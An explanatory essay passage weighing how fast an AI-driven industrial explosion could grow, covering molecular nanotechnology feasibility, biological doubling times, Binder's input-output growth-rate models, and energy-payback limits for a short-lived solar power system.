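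Only one team in the collaboration did experiments. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, told titotal that his team spent ten months on diamond and got only a few blurred images of its surface. A damaged microscope tip can be repaired by pressing it into silicon. Diamond is too hard for this, so the team had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. The team switched to silicon and had more success, though it moved atoms that were already there instead of adding new ones.

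titotal concluded that at the current rate of research, a self-copying factory of Drexler's kind was at least 60 years away, if it was possible at all. He also recalls that in 1999 Yudkowsky expected molecular nanotechnology by 2010. That forecast was badly wrong, but it's a reason to distrust the forecaster's dates more than the physics.

### Placing atoms in 2026

Experimenters at CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa have since achieved the step that the collaboration could not, though on silicon instead of diamond. According to *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, a page on Somewhereville, a company scientist's website, the firm grew out of Nanofactory Corporation, which already existed in 2008 and which the Canadian Bank Note Company bought in 2017.

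Barrera and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Inverted-mode scanning tunneling microscopy for atomically precise fabrication*. Moving strongly bonded atoms reliably requires knowing the exact arrangement of atoms on both the tool and the workpiece, and the arrangement on an ordinary microscope's tip is rarely known that well. In the new method, specially designed molecules on a surface serve as the tools, so all tools of the same type have the same structure. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) report in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* that they used such molecules to place pairs of carbon atoms at prepared sites on a hydrogen-coated silicon surface. A month later, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026) reported adding carbon to clean silicon and removing individual silicon atoms from it.

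These are the company's own reports, and other laboratories still have to repeat the work. If the results hold up, at least some tools can release atoms in the right place, so Smalley's "sticky fingers" problem does not apply to every tool. Very few working reactions have been reported so far.

A factory is much further off. *Nanosystems* includes a gear of about 3,500 atoms, which would take about 1,750 steps to build two atoms at a time. If each step worked 99% of the time and nobody could repair a mistake, only one attempt in about 40 million would produce a perfect copy. At 99.99%, 84% of attempts would. Making useful quantities is harder still. A microscope that added one atom a second would take 1.6 billion years to build a millionth of a gram of diamond, so the method can't produce anything useful until vast numbers of tools work in parallel, and people can't build those tools one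 at a time.

### Could a superintelligence do it in a few years?

In a reply to titotal, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that what matters is whether a million superintelligences could succeed within a few years, not the record of human researchers. He thought a general-purpose, self-copying factory was about 80% likely to be physically possible if it had to be made of diamond-like material, and 95% likely if it could be made of anything. He guessed that there was a 50% chance that something like it would actually appear, but only about a 5% chance that it would be made of diamond-like material.

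titotal put the chance for diamond-like material at no more than 10%, because a single unworkable step would ruin the whole scheme. But he was over 95% confident that some self-copying machine more impressive than bacteria is possible. They disagree much more about time. titotal expects experiments to be the bottleneck. If people do the laboratory work, it will go at a human pace, and he thinks an automated laboratory would probably take more than a few years to build. Kokotajlo answers that people could simply carry out the AIs' instructions, which would be faster than human research, and that an automated laboratory might take less than a year or two. Neither offers much evidence for his figure, and Kokotajlo says openly that he made up the 50%.

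The Ottawa results help the case for molecular nanotechnology a little, because they show that titotal was too pessimistic about the first step, at least on silicon. But the company and its predecessor needed at least eighteen years to get those results. A superintelligence might have thought of the new method in an afternoon, but it would still have had to make the molecules, prepare clean surfaces and find out why particular runs failed. How much time it would have saved depends on how much of the eighteen years went on thinking, laboratory work and waiting for money, and nobody has published that breakdown.

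Yudkowsky replied that he now mostly speaks of "covalently bonded" machines (ones held together by strong chemical bonds), because the word "diamondoid" leads people to worry that there is no known way to build diamond. The new term covers many more materials, which makes his claim easier to defend. But as another commenter, Muireall, points out, much of diamond's appeal was its stiffness, which lets a machine place atoms precisely every time. With softer materials, parts drift, steps sometimes fail, and the machine needs extra parts for repair and recycling. This makes it more like a living cell, and it loses much of its advantage over one.

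Readers of the LessWrong copy, *diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, argued about whether the change of material should lower anyone's confidence. One compared Yudkowsky to somebody who insists that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode and, when an expert says the boilers are fine, insists that it will hit a sandbank instead. In that reader's view, he could still be right, but people should believe him somewhat less than before. That seems fair, because although one failed design is weak evidence against all possible designs, this was the one its supporters had studied most.

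Ben Snodin, who collects research on the risks of advanced nanotechnology, expects the technology to arrive relatively late even in a world with superintelligence, because it is so hard to develop, though it may still be only a short time away. Davidson and Hadshar also put it last, after a stage in which AI directs human workers and another in which robots run factories without people. If they are right, nanotechnology could not start an industrial explosion, but it could determine how fast one eventually becomes.

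### Doubling times in nature

To estimate that top speed, Davidson and Hadshar look at how fast living things multiply. Some bacteria double in hours, but may be too simple to grow into a whole economy. Fruit flies have brains and can double in days. Rats, a more cautious comparison, take about six weeks in good conditions. They therefore treat doubling times of days or weeks as an upper bound on how fast an industrial explosion could become. Davidson and Hadshar call the paper a rough research note.

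| Organism | Doubling time in good conditions | What it grows on |
|---|---|---|
| Some bacteria | Hours or less | Sugars and other nutrients |
| Fastest known algae | Just over two hours | Light, carbon dioxide and minerals |
| Many other algae | 10 to 20 hours | Light, carbon dioxide and minerals |
| Fruit flies | Days | Yeast and rotting fruit |
| Rats | About six weeks | Grain and other food |

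These figures show that such speeds are possible, but they don't set a maximum. Birds showed that flight was possible, and aircraft now carry ten thousand times as much cargo at more than ten times the speed, by Yudkowsky and Soares's figures. A rat also has to fight infections, find a mate and escape predators, so a machine that only copied itself in a sheltered place might well double faster than any animal of its size.

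The other objection suggests that industry would be slower, because organisms don't make the products of an industrial economy. Smalley's list of things that biology cannot make includes steel, copper and silicon crystals, and covers most of what goes into a power station or a computer. Rats and fruit flies also rely on plants and yeast to do most of the chemistry for them, so a comparable robot factory would receive finished motors and chips and only have to assemble them. Algae are a better comparison because they start from light, air and minerals, but no alga is known to make copper wire.

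Fast doubling also never lasts long. If a single bacterium doubled every 20 minutes for two days, its descendants would weigh several thousand times as much as the Earth. Real bacteria run out of food, or sometimes of one scarce ingredient, long before that. *grey goo is unlikely*, an essay on self-copying machines, notes that a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria. Machines made mostly of carbon might need less iron, but anything else they needed in small amounts could stop them in the same way.

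Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the machines might multiply first and then switch to building more complicated things, perhaps on instructions from an AI. That would answer much of the second objection, provided the machines could handle metals and semiconductors as well as carbon. Otherwise, mines, smelters and chip factories would still have to grow by ordinary means, and the whole economy could not double in days just because one part did. So the biological figures are good evidence that something complex can double within days or weeks, but weak evidence that an industrial economy can.

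Even machines that could build anything would need power to run at night. Damon Binder, who designed the solar power system that robots might double in weeks, points out that nanomachines that store power or send it over long distances still have to build the storage and the conductors. Supplying one gigawatt through a twelve-hour night takes 43 terajoules. Hydrogen and oxygen release about 13 megajoules per kilogram, so even a perfectly efficient store would have to hold about 3,300 tonnes of them, not counting the tanks. Each time the machines doubled, the store would have to double too. Machines that worked only by day, wherever the sunlight fell, could do without most of the storage and conductors, but they would be idle about half the time.

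## How fast could industry copy itself if machines did all the work?

The fastest organisms double within hours, but to copy itself an industrial economy must make everything its factories contain, including things those organisms don't make, such as copper wire. Today, extra factories would be of little use without more workers to run them. If robots could do every job, factories could make the workers too, and growth would depend on how quickly all the machines, mines and power stations together could produce another set. Official statistics give a rough idea of how long this would take with present methods.

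### From directed workers to robot factories

In Davidson and Hadshar's Forethought note, an industrial explosion begins with AI directing human workers, before robots replace them. This stage needs hardly any new machinery. Workers would carry phones or other sensors so that an AI could see and hear what they did, advise each of them, and plan the work of whole factories.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Within a firm, the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, so good advice might double each worker's output. The top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, so bringing other firms up to their level might triple output. Office workers who lose their jobs to AI and move into manual work might double it again. Multiplying two, three and two gives twelve, which they round to ten. According to a forum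 summary of the Forethought note, this could happen within a few years.

Some of this is probably double counting, since productive workers are one reason a firm does well. Better instructions also can't add furnaces to a steelworks.

In the robot stage, machines do all the physical work. Many factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, and together they could reproduce the whole set, though no single robot would copy itself. The world's stock of robots most recently doubled in six years. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long a doubling would take with today's physical technology and plentiful AI labour.

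One way to estimate the doubling time is to compare the value of existing factories with the value they produce each year. In 2022 American manufacturers had buildings and machinery worth $5.4 trillion and added $2.6 trillion of value to the materials they bought. (The note gives these figures in billions, apparently by mistake, since a single advanced chip factory can cost more than $5.4 billion.) If all the added value went into new buildings and machinery, doubling the stock at that rate would take about 2.1 years (5.4 / 2.6). The new factories would also start producing before then, which shortens the doubling time to about 1.4 years.

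Davidson and Hadshar start with the simpler figure of two years and then adjust it. Two factors lengthen the time: factories often take more than a year to build, and robot labour costs money. Two others shorten it: robot factories could run day and night, and better management by AI might cut the time by a factor of two to four. Their final estimate is about a year or less. However, the ratio covers only manufacturing. Factories also need ore and electricity, and power stations require much more capital for each dollar they produce.

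The other method is to estimate how soon a robot would earn back its price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night could do three times as much, and skilled AI control might double that, making its work worth $240,000 a year. If the robot costs $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

Five months is too short, because the robot's price includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. A manufacturer that expects a factory to last ten years charges a tenth of its cost to each year's robots. But if the number of robots doubles in a year, manufacturers have to build a new set of factories that year, and the robots have to earn back the full cost. If the factory accounts for $20,000 of the robot's $100,000 price, doubling every year raises that part to $200,000. The robot then costs $280,000, more than the $240,000 it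 earns in the year. With a doubling every two years, it costs $180,000 and earns $480,000. The robot would break even with a doubling time of about 13 months.

Davidson and Hadshar add that building factories in weeks, instead of the usual one or two years, would be extremely expensive. These corrections raise their estimate to between one and two years, and cheap AI design and management brings it back down to about one. They trust this method less than the other. The main text of their note puts the initial doubling time at around a year, while the appendix ends with "a few years", so their evidence supports only a rough estimate.

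Davidson and Hadshar also expect the pace to increase. In many industries, costs halve after production has doubled a few times, and robots that cost half as much can multiply twice as fast. They think the number of robots will double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. If the first three doublings took a year each, the next three took six months each, and the next three took three months each, the number of robots would grow 512-fold in five and a quarter years. If some essential kind of machine did not get cheaper in this way, it could hold back all the others.

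### Counting the whole supply chain

An input-output table can account for the mines and power stations. It uses official statistics to show what each industry buys from every other, such as how much ore and electricity an aluminium smelter uses. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and his 1945 projection of how much steel the United States would need in 1950 was right to within a couple of percentage points (Binder, 2026, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*). The latest detailed American tables cover 2017, and companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry holds.

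An imaginary economy with only two industries, one making machines and one making electricity, shows how such tables yield a growth rate. Making $100 of machines a year uses up $20 of electricity and requires $100 of installed machines. Generating the $20 of electricity requires another $80 of installed machines, because power stations are expensive. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

This economy has $180 of machines installed. Of the $100 it makes each year, $18 replaces machines that have worn out, leaving $82 for expansion. It can therefore grow by 82/180, or about 46% a year, which doubles it every 18 months. That is its maximum self-reproduction rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the rate for any number of industries, so economists also call it the von Neumann growth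 rate. It is the g in this equation:

x = A x + D x + g B x

Here x lists the yearly output of every industry. A x is what the industries use up, D x is what they need to replace worn-out equipment, and B x is the stock of equipment and buildings they work with. In the example, x is $100 of machines and $20 of electricity. Only one mix of industries allows all of them to grow together at the maximum rate.

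Damon Binder of the charitable funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) solved the equation for the American economy in the first part of his 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion*. His model covers 398 industries plus two he added, for making robots and running data centres. He assumed that every industry keeps its 2017 methods, except that machines replace the workers.

Binder assumes that a mass-produced robot body costs $30,000, because it needs much the same kinds of parts as a car. If it works round the clock in place of people who earn $30 an hour, it does about $260,000 of work a year and pays for itself in six weeks. He also assumes that 10¹⁵ operations a second would match a human brain. A server with eight AI chips could then replace about 130 workers, since people work only about 2,000 hours a year. The brain figure is the middle of a range that spans a factor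 of 10,000, so Binder also considers a case where robots and computing cost ten times as much.

The table gives the growth rate per year, with the doubling time in months in brackets.

| How intensively plants run | Free labour | Robots and computing at expected cost | Ten times that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 0.61 (14) | 0.56 (15) | 0.33 (25) |
| Full capacity within existing shifts | 0.77 (11) | 0.72 (12) | 0.42 (20) |
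| Day and night, with stops for maintenance | 0.85 (10) | 0.79 (11) | 0.46 (18) |
| Every hour of every week | 1.38 (6) | 1.26 (7) | 0.69 (12) |

Binder's central rate is 0.788 a year, a doubling about every ten and a half months, for plants that run day and night with stops for maintenance. He expects a robot economy to do somewhat better, because robots could maintain machines faster than people do. (These are his revised figures from May 2026, which are moderately lower than his original ones.)

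In Binder's table, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time from ten and a half months to eighteen. That is a large difference, though he tells general readers it would not be significant for growth. Eighteen months is still extremely fast by historical standards.

The table also shows that running every existing plant for every hour of the week would roughly double output. Binder also cites evidence that in a typical manufacturing industry, a plant near the top in productivity gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant, and he thinks AI could close perhaps a third of that gap. So most of the tenfold gain that Davidson and Hadshar expect from AI-directed workers would probably come only after new factories are built.

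Timothy B. Lee's worry about robots wearing out quickly matters less in such an economy. At Binder's central rate, the robot industry has to make 79 additional robots a year for every 100 at work. If robots last ten years, it must also make about ten replacements. If they last only one year, it must make a hundred replacements, which brings the total to about twice that for ten-year robots. Robots that wore out in a month would be a serious problem, because the total would be about fourteen times that for ten-year robots.

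In the mix of industries that would grow fastest, machinery rises from today's 1.1% of output to 17%, primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%, and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%. Robots make up only 1.4% and data centres 0.5%, so most of the effort goes into heavy industry.

Some other estimates are much faster. Overcoming Bias' *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* argues that factories today can double their physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, and that an economy with machine workers might therefore double every month or so. Binder's rate is probably slower because he includes the buildings, mines and power stations that the factories depend on.

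Results for other countries are close to the American one. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries, using only 45 broad industries. The rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France and average 0.54, excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, where he considers the data unreliable. The rough agreement with Davidson and Hadshar is weaker support than it seems, because they thank Binder and a colleague for suggesting the approach behind their estimate from manufacturing capital.

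### What slows the growth

As miners use up the best ores, they have to dig up and crush more rock for each tonne of metal. Binder estimates that after the first several doublings of the economy, copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much equipment per tonne, and iron mines about 1.5 times as much. Together, these increases would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02, because mining is a small part of the economy.

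Oil and gas matter much more. If extracting them took five times as much capital, the rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.58, and if it took twenty times as much, to 0.23. An economy that switched to electricity would avoid this but would have to build expensive power stations. In the two-industry example, doubling the capital needed for electricity cuts the growth rate from 46% to 28%. Using costs projected for 2030, Binder calculates a rate of 0.50 if all the electricity comes from nuclear power and 0.45 if it comes from solar panels with four hours of battery storage. Either way, the economy doubles in about a year and a half.

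A reader on LessWrong objected that four hours of storage would not make solar power reliable, and Binder agreed. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* analyzes energy separately, using the time a power system takes to produce as much energy as was used to build it.

Construction delays greatly slow an economy that grows this fast. If every machine in the two-industry example takes a year to install, the machines that start work today were made last year, when the economy was smaller. This cuts the growth rate from 46% to about 31%.

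At present interest rates, a two-year delay adds only about 10% to the cost of a factory. At Binder's central growth rate, the economy could have grown almost fivefold in those two years, so tying up machinery and materials in a building site means forgoing a lot of growth. If buildings took an average of two years to come into use, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.49. Delays matter less when growth is slower, so Binder has to solve for the delay and the growth rate together.

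The length of the delays is uncertain. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Builders commit materials gradually, so the average delay is about half the construction time. Binder thinks robot crews could finish large factories in three to six months, which would make the average delay two to three months. With a delay of three months for buildings and about five weeks for equipment, the growth rate is 0.70. His combined estimate uses a more cautious six months for buildings, and one month for equipment.

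An economy also grows more slowly if people consume part of what it makes. Economists often calculate how much people would choose to save with a formula named after Frank Ramsey:

growth rate = (r − ρ) / η

Here r is the maximum self-reproduction rate, ρ is how heavily people discount the future, and η is how quickly additional consumption loses its value to them. Setting ρ to about 0.1 and η to about 1.5 reproduces Binder's results. The table adds his assumptions one at a time, with plants running day and night.

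| Assumption added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computing at expected cost | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Twice the capital for mining and fossil fuels | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Part of output consumed | 0.32 | 26 months |

Binder intends the doubled capital cost for mining and fossil fuels to also cover a switch to renewable energy, but this looks too optimistic. His calculation for solar power with batteries gives 0.45, well below the 0.70 in the table. If delays reduce 0.45 by the same proportion, the rate before consumption is about 0.38, a doubling every 22 months. With consumption it falls to about 0.19, a doubling every three years and eight months. That is still roughly ten times as fast as an economy growing at 2% a year.

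### Getting there from today's economy

The United States makes far too few machines and too little metal to start growing at the maximum rate straight away. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder considers how long the change would take. He begins with a simple case in which investors build a fully automated sector alongside the existing economy. The sector reinvests everything it makes, while the rest of the economy stays the same size and keeps supplying it with equipment. Total output then doubles after this many years:

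ln(1 + g × k / s) / g

Here g is the maximum rate, k is the value of the capital needed for one dollar of yearly output, and s is the share of the existing economy's output that goes into the new sector. Changing s has a relatively small effect because it is inside a logarithm, and because the automated sector soon does nearly all the building itself. The doubling takes about five years if s is 13%, roughly the share that the United States already invests in buildings, equipment and housing, and about twelve years if s is 0.1%.

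A more realistic version of the model covers 71 industries. A planner decides what each industry builds and how much of its capacity it uses, while people keep consuming as much as they do today. For almost any long-term goal, the planner's best strategy is to shift first towards the mix of industries that grows fastest, and make the desired products later. Economists call this result the turnpike theorem, after a driver who detours to reach a fast road.

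Machinery and metals double within months, because present output is small compared with what rapid growth needs. Utilities, mainly electricity, grow much more slowly because they are already large and need a lot of capital. Binder uses utility output as a stand-in for the size of the whole economy because everything depends on energy.

| Utilities reach | Plants run as now | Plants run day and night |
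|---|---|---|
| Twice today's output | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Four times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| Eight times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

These times leave out construction delays. If plants run day and night, construction delays last half a year, and half of all output is invested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the next 2.3 years. With a one-year delay and 30% of output invested, a little above today's level, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Investing more than about 70% of output hardly helps, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster.

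Repurposing existing assets doesn't save much time either. The United States has about $50 trillion of them, but much of this is housing and other property that is in use or would make poor factories. Even if builders could repurpose an unrealistically large share of these assets, the first doubling would come only a few months earlier.

If plants run day and night, Binder's model has about 20 million robots after four years and hundreds of millions after eight. This is faster than Lee's ten to twenty years, but the two estimates are closer than they look. Binder starts counting when robots can already do every job, while Lee includes the time needed to make them cheap and repairable. Binder's timeline would be longer if it included the time investors would take to react and the slower pace of the first automated factories, but shorter if some of the shift towards automation had happened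 before his starting date.

### Cheaper buildings and old methods

For the central rate, Binder assumes that robots work in factories designed for people. A mine without people needs no offices, payroll department or drivers' cabs. Removing such things and allowing for faster construction raises the growth rate to 0.88. Binder considers this change the best supported, and most of the saving comes from office space.

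Equipment could also be cheaper and less durable. A machine that lasts thirty years makes sense when the economy grows slowly, but if the economy doubles every year, the machine is a negligible part of the total for nearly all of its working life. Binder expects robots to cost about 8% of a human wage, which might also make it worthwhile to use more labour and less machinery. With all these changes and better-run plants, he calculates rates of 1.28 to 1.41, or a doubling about every six months.

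Old methods could be useful for the same reason. By Binder's calculation, the American economy's maximum self-reproduction rate with free labour has more than halved since 1947, because firms have replaced workers with expensive equipment. A 1947 steelworks needed more people but less capital per tonne of steel. Binder let a computer choose between methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 for up to 97 kinds of product. He found a rate of 1.12 when he used only products he could compare in physical units and left out what human workers need. With more products and his other improvements, the rate reached 1.69 to 1.84, a doubling in about five months or slightly less.

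His central range for the growth rate with existing or past technology is 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. The upper half of that range is much less certain than the original estimate of 0.79. The AI model Claude estimated the limits on how much cheaper each kind of equipment could be made by listing its main components, without measurements. Many products have also changed so much since 1947 that the comparisons are doubtful. The estimates assume that builders match the fastest construction on record and never wait for a permit.

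Delays also reduce the benefit of making machines more productive. If every machine in the two-industry example produced twice as much, the growth rate would rise from 46% to 101% without delays, but only from 31% to 54% with a one-year installation delay. As growth speeds up, shortening the delay becomes more important than increasing each machine's output.

### How far can the calculation be trusted?

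Fin Moorhouse interviewed Binder in the podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026). The person who shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. Binder similarly writes in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, and adds that they may be right.

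His calculation still weakens the view that supply chains would hold growth to a few per cent a year even if machines did all the work. For that view to be right, his rates would have to be about ten times too high, and none of the corrections he tests lowers them by nearly that much under realistic assumptions.

Binder assumes that the research needed to make AI and robotic workers is already finished. In a reply to a reader, posted as djbinder, he accepts that growth could be much slower if the necessary computing cost a thousand times more than he assumes. He expects such costs to fall before long, but his calculation would start only after that happened.

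Machines might also fail to learn a few tasks. Binder argues that people could move into those tasks from all the others. If humans still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. On his timetable, that growth would take roughly six to nine years without construction delays, and he thinks engineers would probably have automated the remaining tasks by then.

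This answer is good for work that most people can learn, such as packing boxes, but weaker for work that takes years of training. If only the 5% of workers who already do an essential task can do it, production can't grow until others learn it. That could still slow growth severely in the first few years.

Another reader asked whether factories could double their output of the most advanced chips every year with present technology. Chip production is very complex and expands slowly, so the reader thought it might limit the growth of everything else, perhaps after a few doublings. On Binder's figures, if one robot needs 10¹⁵ operations a second, one server can control about thirty robots. Controlling 200 million robots would alone take about 53 million AI chips, or ten times as many if his estimate of the brain's computation is ten times too low.

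Binder, commenting as djbinder, replied that chips are too small a share of the necessary capital to limit long-run growth, and that a larger industry can compensate for long waiting times. For example, if a chip-making machine takes two years from order to use and the economy grows at a continuous rate of 0.6 a year, its makers have to start about 3.3 times as many machines as they would without the wait. He added that he had not studied the question in detail and that a broad industry category might be hiding the bottleneck.

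Binder's model assumes that chip factories have the same capital needs as the average for the electronics industry, although they probably need far more. It also assumes that any industry can expand if it gets the right inputs. But only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and it relies on suppliers with rare skills. A superintelligence might quickly train robots in those skills, or design AI that runs on older kinds of chip, which are easier to make. Chip production therefore seems more likely to delay the first few doublings than to limit the growth rate permanently.

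Rapid growth also requires the owners of the machines to reinvest most of what they make. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half would double every 20 months, and he expects competition to keep investment high. If two countries start out equal and can both grow at 0.8 a year, one that reinvests everything will produce about twice as much after two years as one that reinvests half. A commenter on LessWrong wondered who would want so many goods, and others answered that an arms race can absorb any amount of production. But how much owners would reinvest depends on what people and governments want, which can't be predicted from production data.

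Governments could also forbid or delay the building. Binder argues that stopping it everywhere would be very hard, because any country that allowed it would soon be much richer than the others. He considers a few years of slow adoption unimportant, since nobody knows whether AI that can do all human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for predicting when an industrial explosion will happen, but a few years matters for the speed of takeoff after such AI arrives, because the first doubling in his model takes only about that long.

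## How far could growth go before energy and materials ran short?

Even if chips, skills and politics caused no delays and robots reinvested everything they made, physics would still limit how fast their economy could grow and how large it could become. The energy needed to build each new power plant sets a minimum doubling time. Land, ores, sunlight and the amount of heat the planet can shed set a maximum size.

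The faster an economy grows, the sooner it reaches the limits on its size. If an economy that doubles every year already uses a quarter of all the copper it can get, it will run out in two years. A discovery that doubled the copper supply would give it only one more year.

### How much energy does a material need?

Iron and aluminium occur in the ground combined with oxygen, and separating the metals from the oxygen takes energy. The second law of thermodynamics sets the minimum for any process at about 6.6 megajoules per kilogram of iron and 29 per kilogram of aluminium.

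In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder compares such floors with actual industrial energy use. The best plants for both metals need only about twice the minimum, and decades of engineering have barely changed that ratio. So even a superintelligence could do little more than halve the energy per kilogram. Getting closer to the minimum would also require building more elaborate equipment first.

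Common copper ores contain sulphur, which releases energy as it reacts with oxygen, so in theory producing copper needs no net energy. In practice it does, because miners have to dig up and crush about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal.

A designer can save much more energy by using less material, and solar power leaves a lot of room to do this.

### Energy payback time

The energy payback time of a power system is the time it needs to deliver as much energy as its construction used. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 a day, it pays back in ten days. Even if everything else were free, an economy that ran on such panels could not grow faster than this:

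maximum growth rate = 1 / energy payback time

In this example the maximum is 0.1 a day, or a doubling every week.

Today's large solar farms have a payback time of about a year. Binder also calculated payback times from the American input-output tables, assuming that robots do all the work, factories never stop, and solar farms replace fossil fuels. Under these assumptions, electricity generation has a payback time of 1.57 years, by far the longest of the industries he lists. That alone limits the growth rate to 0.64 a year, and the whole economy grows at only 0.48 a year, doubling every 17 months. With today's fuels, the same economy could double every seven months.

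### A power system built to last one year

Most of the material in a modern solar panel is there to keep it working outdoors for 25 years, and most of that durability is wasted if the number of panels doubles every few weeks. With help from Claude, Binder designed a power system that lasts one year and uses as little material as possible.

The panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick. Robots unroll it over the ground and staple it down, much as farmers lay plastic sheeting over their fields. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, including the staples. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light well, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. The upper layer absorbs visible light and the lower one absorbs infrared. Together they should turn about a quarter of the sunlight into electricity. After losses, that gives an average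 of 40 watts per square metre over day and night at a sunny site.

Transmitting solar electricity 1,000 km takes more material than collecting it. For each kilowatt delivered, the panels weigh less than 4 kg, while the power line and its towers weigh about 16 kg.

To supply power at night, Binder chose iron–air batteries, which store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust. Chemical bonds limit how much energy a kilogram of any battery can hold, and making the battery's materials takes energy to change similar bonds. Iron ore reduces the energy needed because it requires almost no processing. Even so, making the battery takes 3.8 megajoules for each megajoule it can store, and it returns only about 55% of the electricity used to charge it.

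The table shows the energy payback times in days. The last column assumes that every material takes only the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows.

| Distance to users | No storage | With storage | With storage, at the thermodynamic floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 1.7 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| 100 km | 2.7 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 km | 12.3 | 10.4 | 3.4 |
| 3,000 km | 43.1 | 28.4 | 9.9 |

On long power lines, batteries save more energy than they require. Without them, the line has to carry the whole midday peak and then sits idle all night, so it needs about two and a half times as much metal.

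### Adding the factories

These payback times leave out the energy used to build smelters and other factories. This makes little difference in a slow-growing economy, because a smelter spreads its construction energy over decades of output. But in an economy that grows at a rate g per day, the average smelter is only 1/g days old and has produced very little.

Binder estimated how much energy each of 36 kinds of plant takes to build. A cell for smelting aluminium, for example, takes as much energy to build as goes into 16 days' worth of the metal it makes. For the system with storage and a 1,000 km line, the total comes to:

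payback time in days = 10.4 + 154 × g

At the fastest possible growth, g multiplied by the payback time is exactly 1, which gives:

154 g² + 10.4 g = 1

The solution is g = 0.0536 a day, which means doubling about every 13 days. The factories raise the payback time from 10.4 days to almost 19.

Construction and processing times lengthen the doubling time to 16 days. Most of the plants would take two or three weeks to build, but an aluminium cell might take five, because its lining cracks if it heats up too quickly. Refining copper takes about a week, since a stronger current would spoil the metal. A solar field that robots finish at sunset produces nothing until morning. Transport adds more delays, but even with twelve days of waiting at every link in the supply chain, Binder's designs can double in between ten days and a month.

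Better chemistry would not shorten the doubling time very much. If every material in the power system took only the minimum energy to produce, the 10.4 in the equation would become 3.4 and the doubling time would fall from 13 days to 10. If the energy for building factories fell by the same proportion, the doubling time would be about 6 days.

### How far to trust the thirteen days

Nobody has built such a system, and several parts of it exist only in laboratories or on paper:

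- **The panels.** Laboratory cells with two perovskite layers have reached 28% efficiency, but nobody makes them on a large scale, and these would have to survive a year outdoors.
- **The battery.** One of its catalysts has worked for only hundreds of hours, while the design calls for a year. Simpler catalysts would lower the efficiency from 55% to about 50%.
- **The factories.** Claude estimated how light each plant could be and how long it would take to build. The delivery vehicles look especially optimistic, because they tie up only about a nineteenth as much energy, relative to their work, as American trucking does now.

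The result does not depend heavily on any one of these assumptions. Using today's trucking figure adds less than three days to the doubling time. A short-lived catalyst would also matter little at first, because the average battery would be less than three weeks old. When Binder repeated the calculation with the equipment American industry uses today per dollar of output, the doubling time was 32 days. The evidence therefore supports a doubling time of weeks, but not a figure as exact as 13 days.

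The calculation covers only the energy supply, so it gives an upper limit on growth. The larger uncertainty is whether other industries could grow as fast. In Binder's model of the present economy, completely free energy would raise the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, a doubling every five and a half months, because machine tools, steel and similar goods would then limit growth. He thinks mining and smelting could probably be made much faster, but he is less sure about robots, vehicles and chips, whose long supply chains are hard to analyse from physics alone. With standard industrial methods, he expects the whole economy to double roughly every year.

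### Eight doublings to cover the land

Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 18 terawatts (a terawatt is a trillion watts). In Binder's largest case, his panels cover all the land on Earth and supply about 6,000 terawatts. That is about 333 times current use, so energy use would reach it after only about 8.4 doublings.

Growth would reach the limit set by using all land in four and a half months at one doubling every 16 days, in a little over eight years at one doubling a year, and in less than three centuries at 2% a year. People would presumably object to losing their farms and forests long before then, so the all-land case is useful only as a ceiling.

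Some minerals would run short much earlier. The table compares what the power system needs with world reserves, the deposits miners could profitably extract now. The last column gives the ratio of the two.

| Element | Needed for 6 petawatts (million tonnes) | Reserves (million tonnes) | Power at which reserves run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 18 | 0.19 at most | 60 TW |
| Iodine | 541 | 6.3 | 70 TW |
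| Tin | 74 | 6.0 | 480 TW |
| Nickel | 1,546 | 140 | 540 TW |
| Copper | 5,269 | 980 | 1,100 TW |
| Iron | 163,971 | 87,000 | 3,200 TW |

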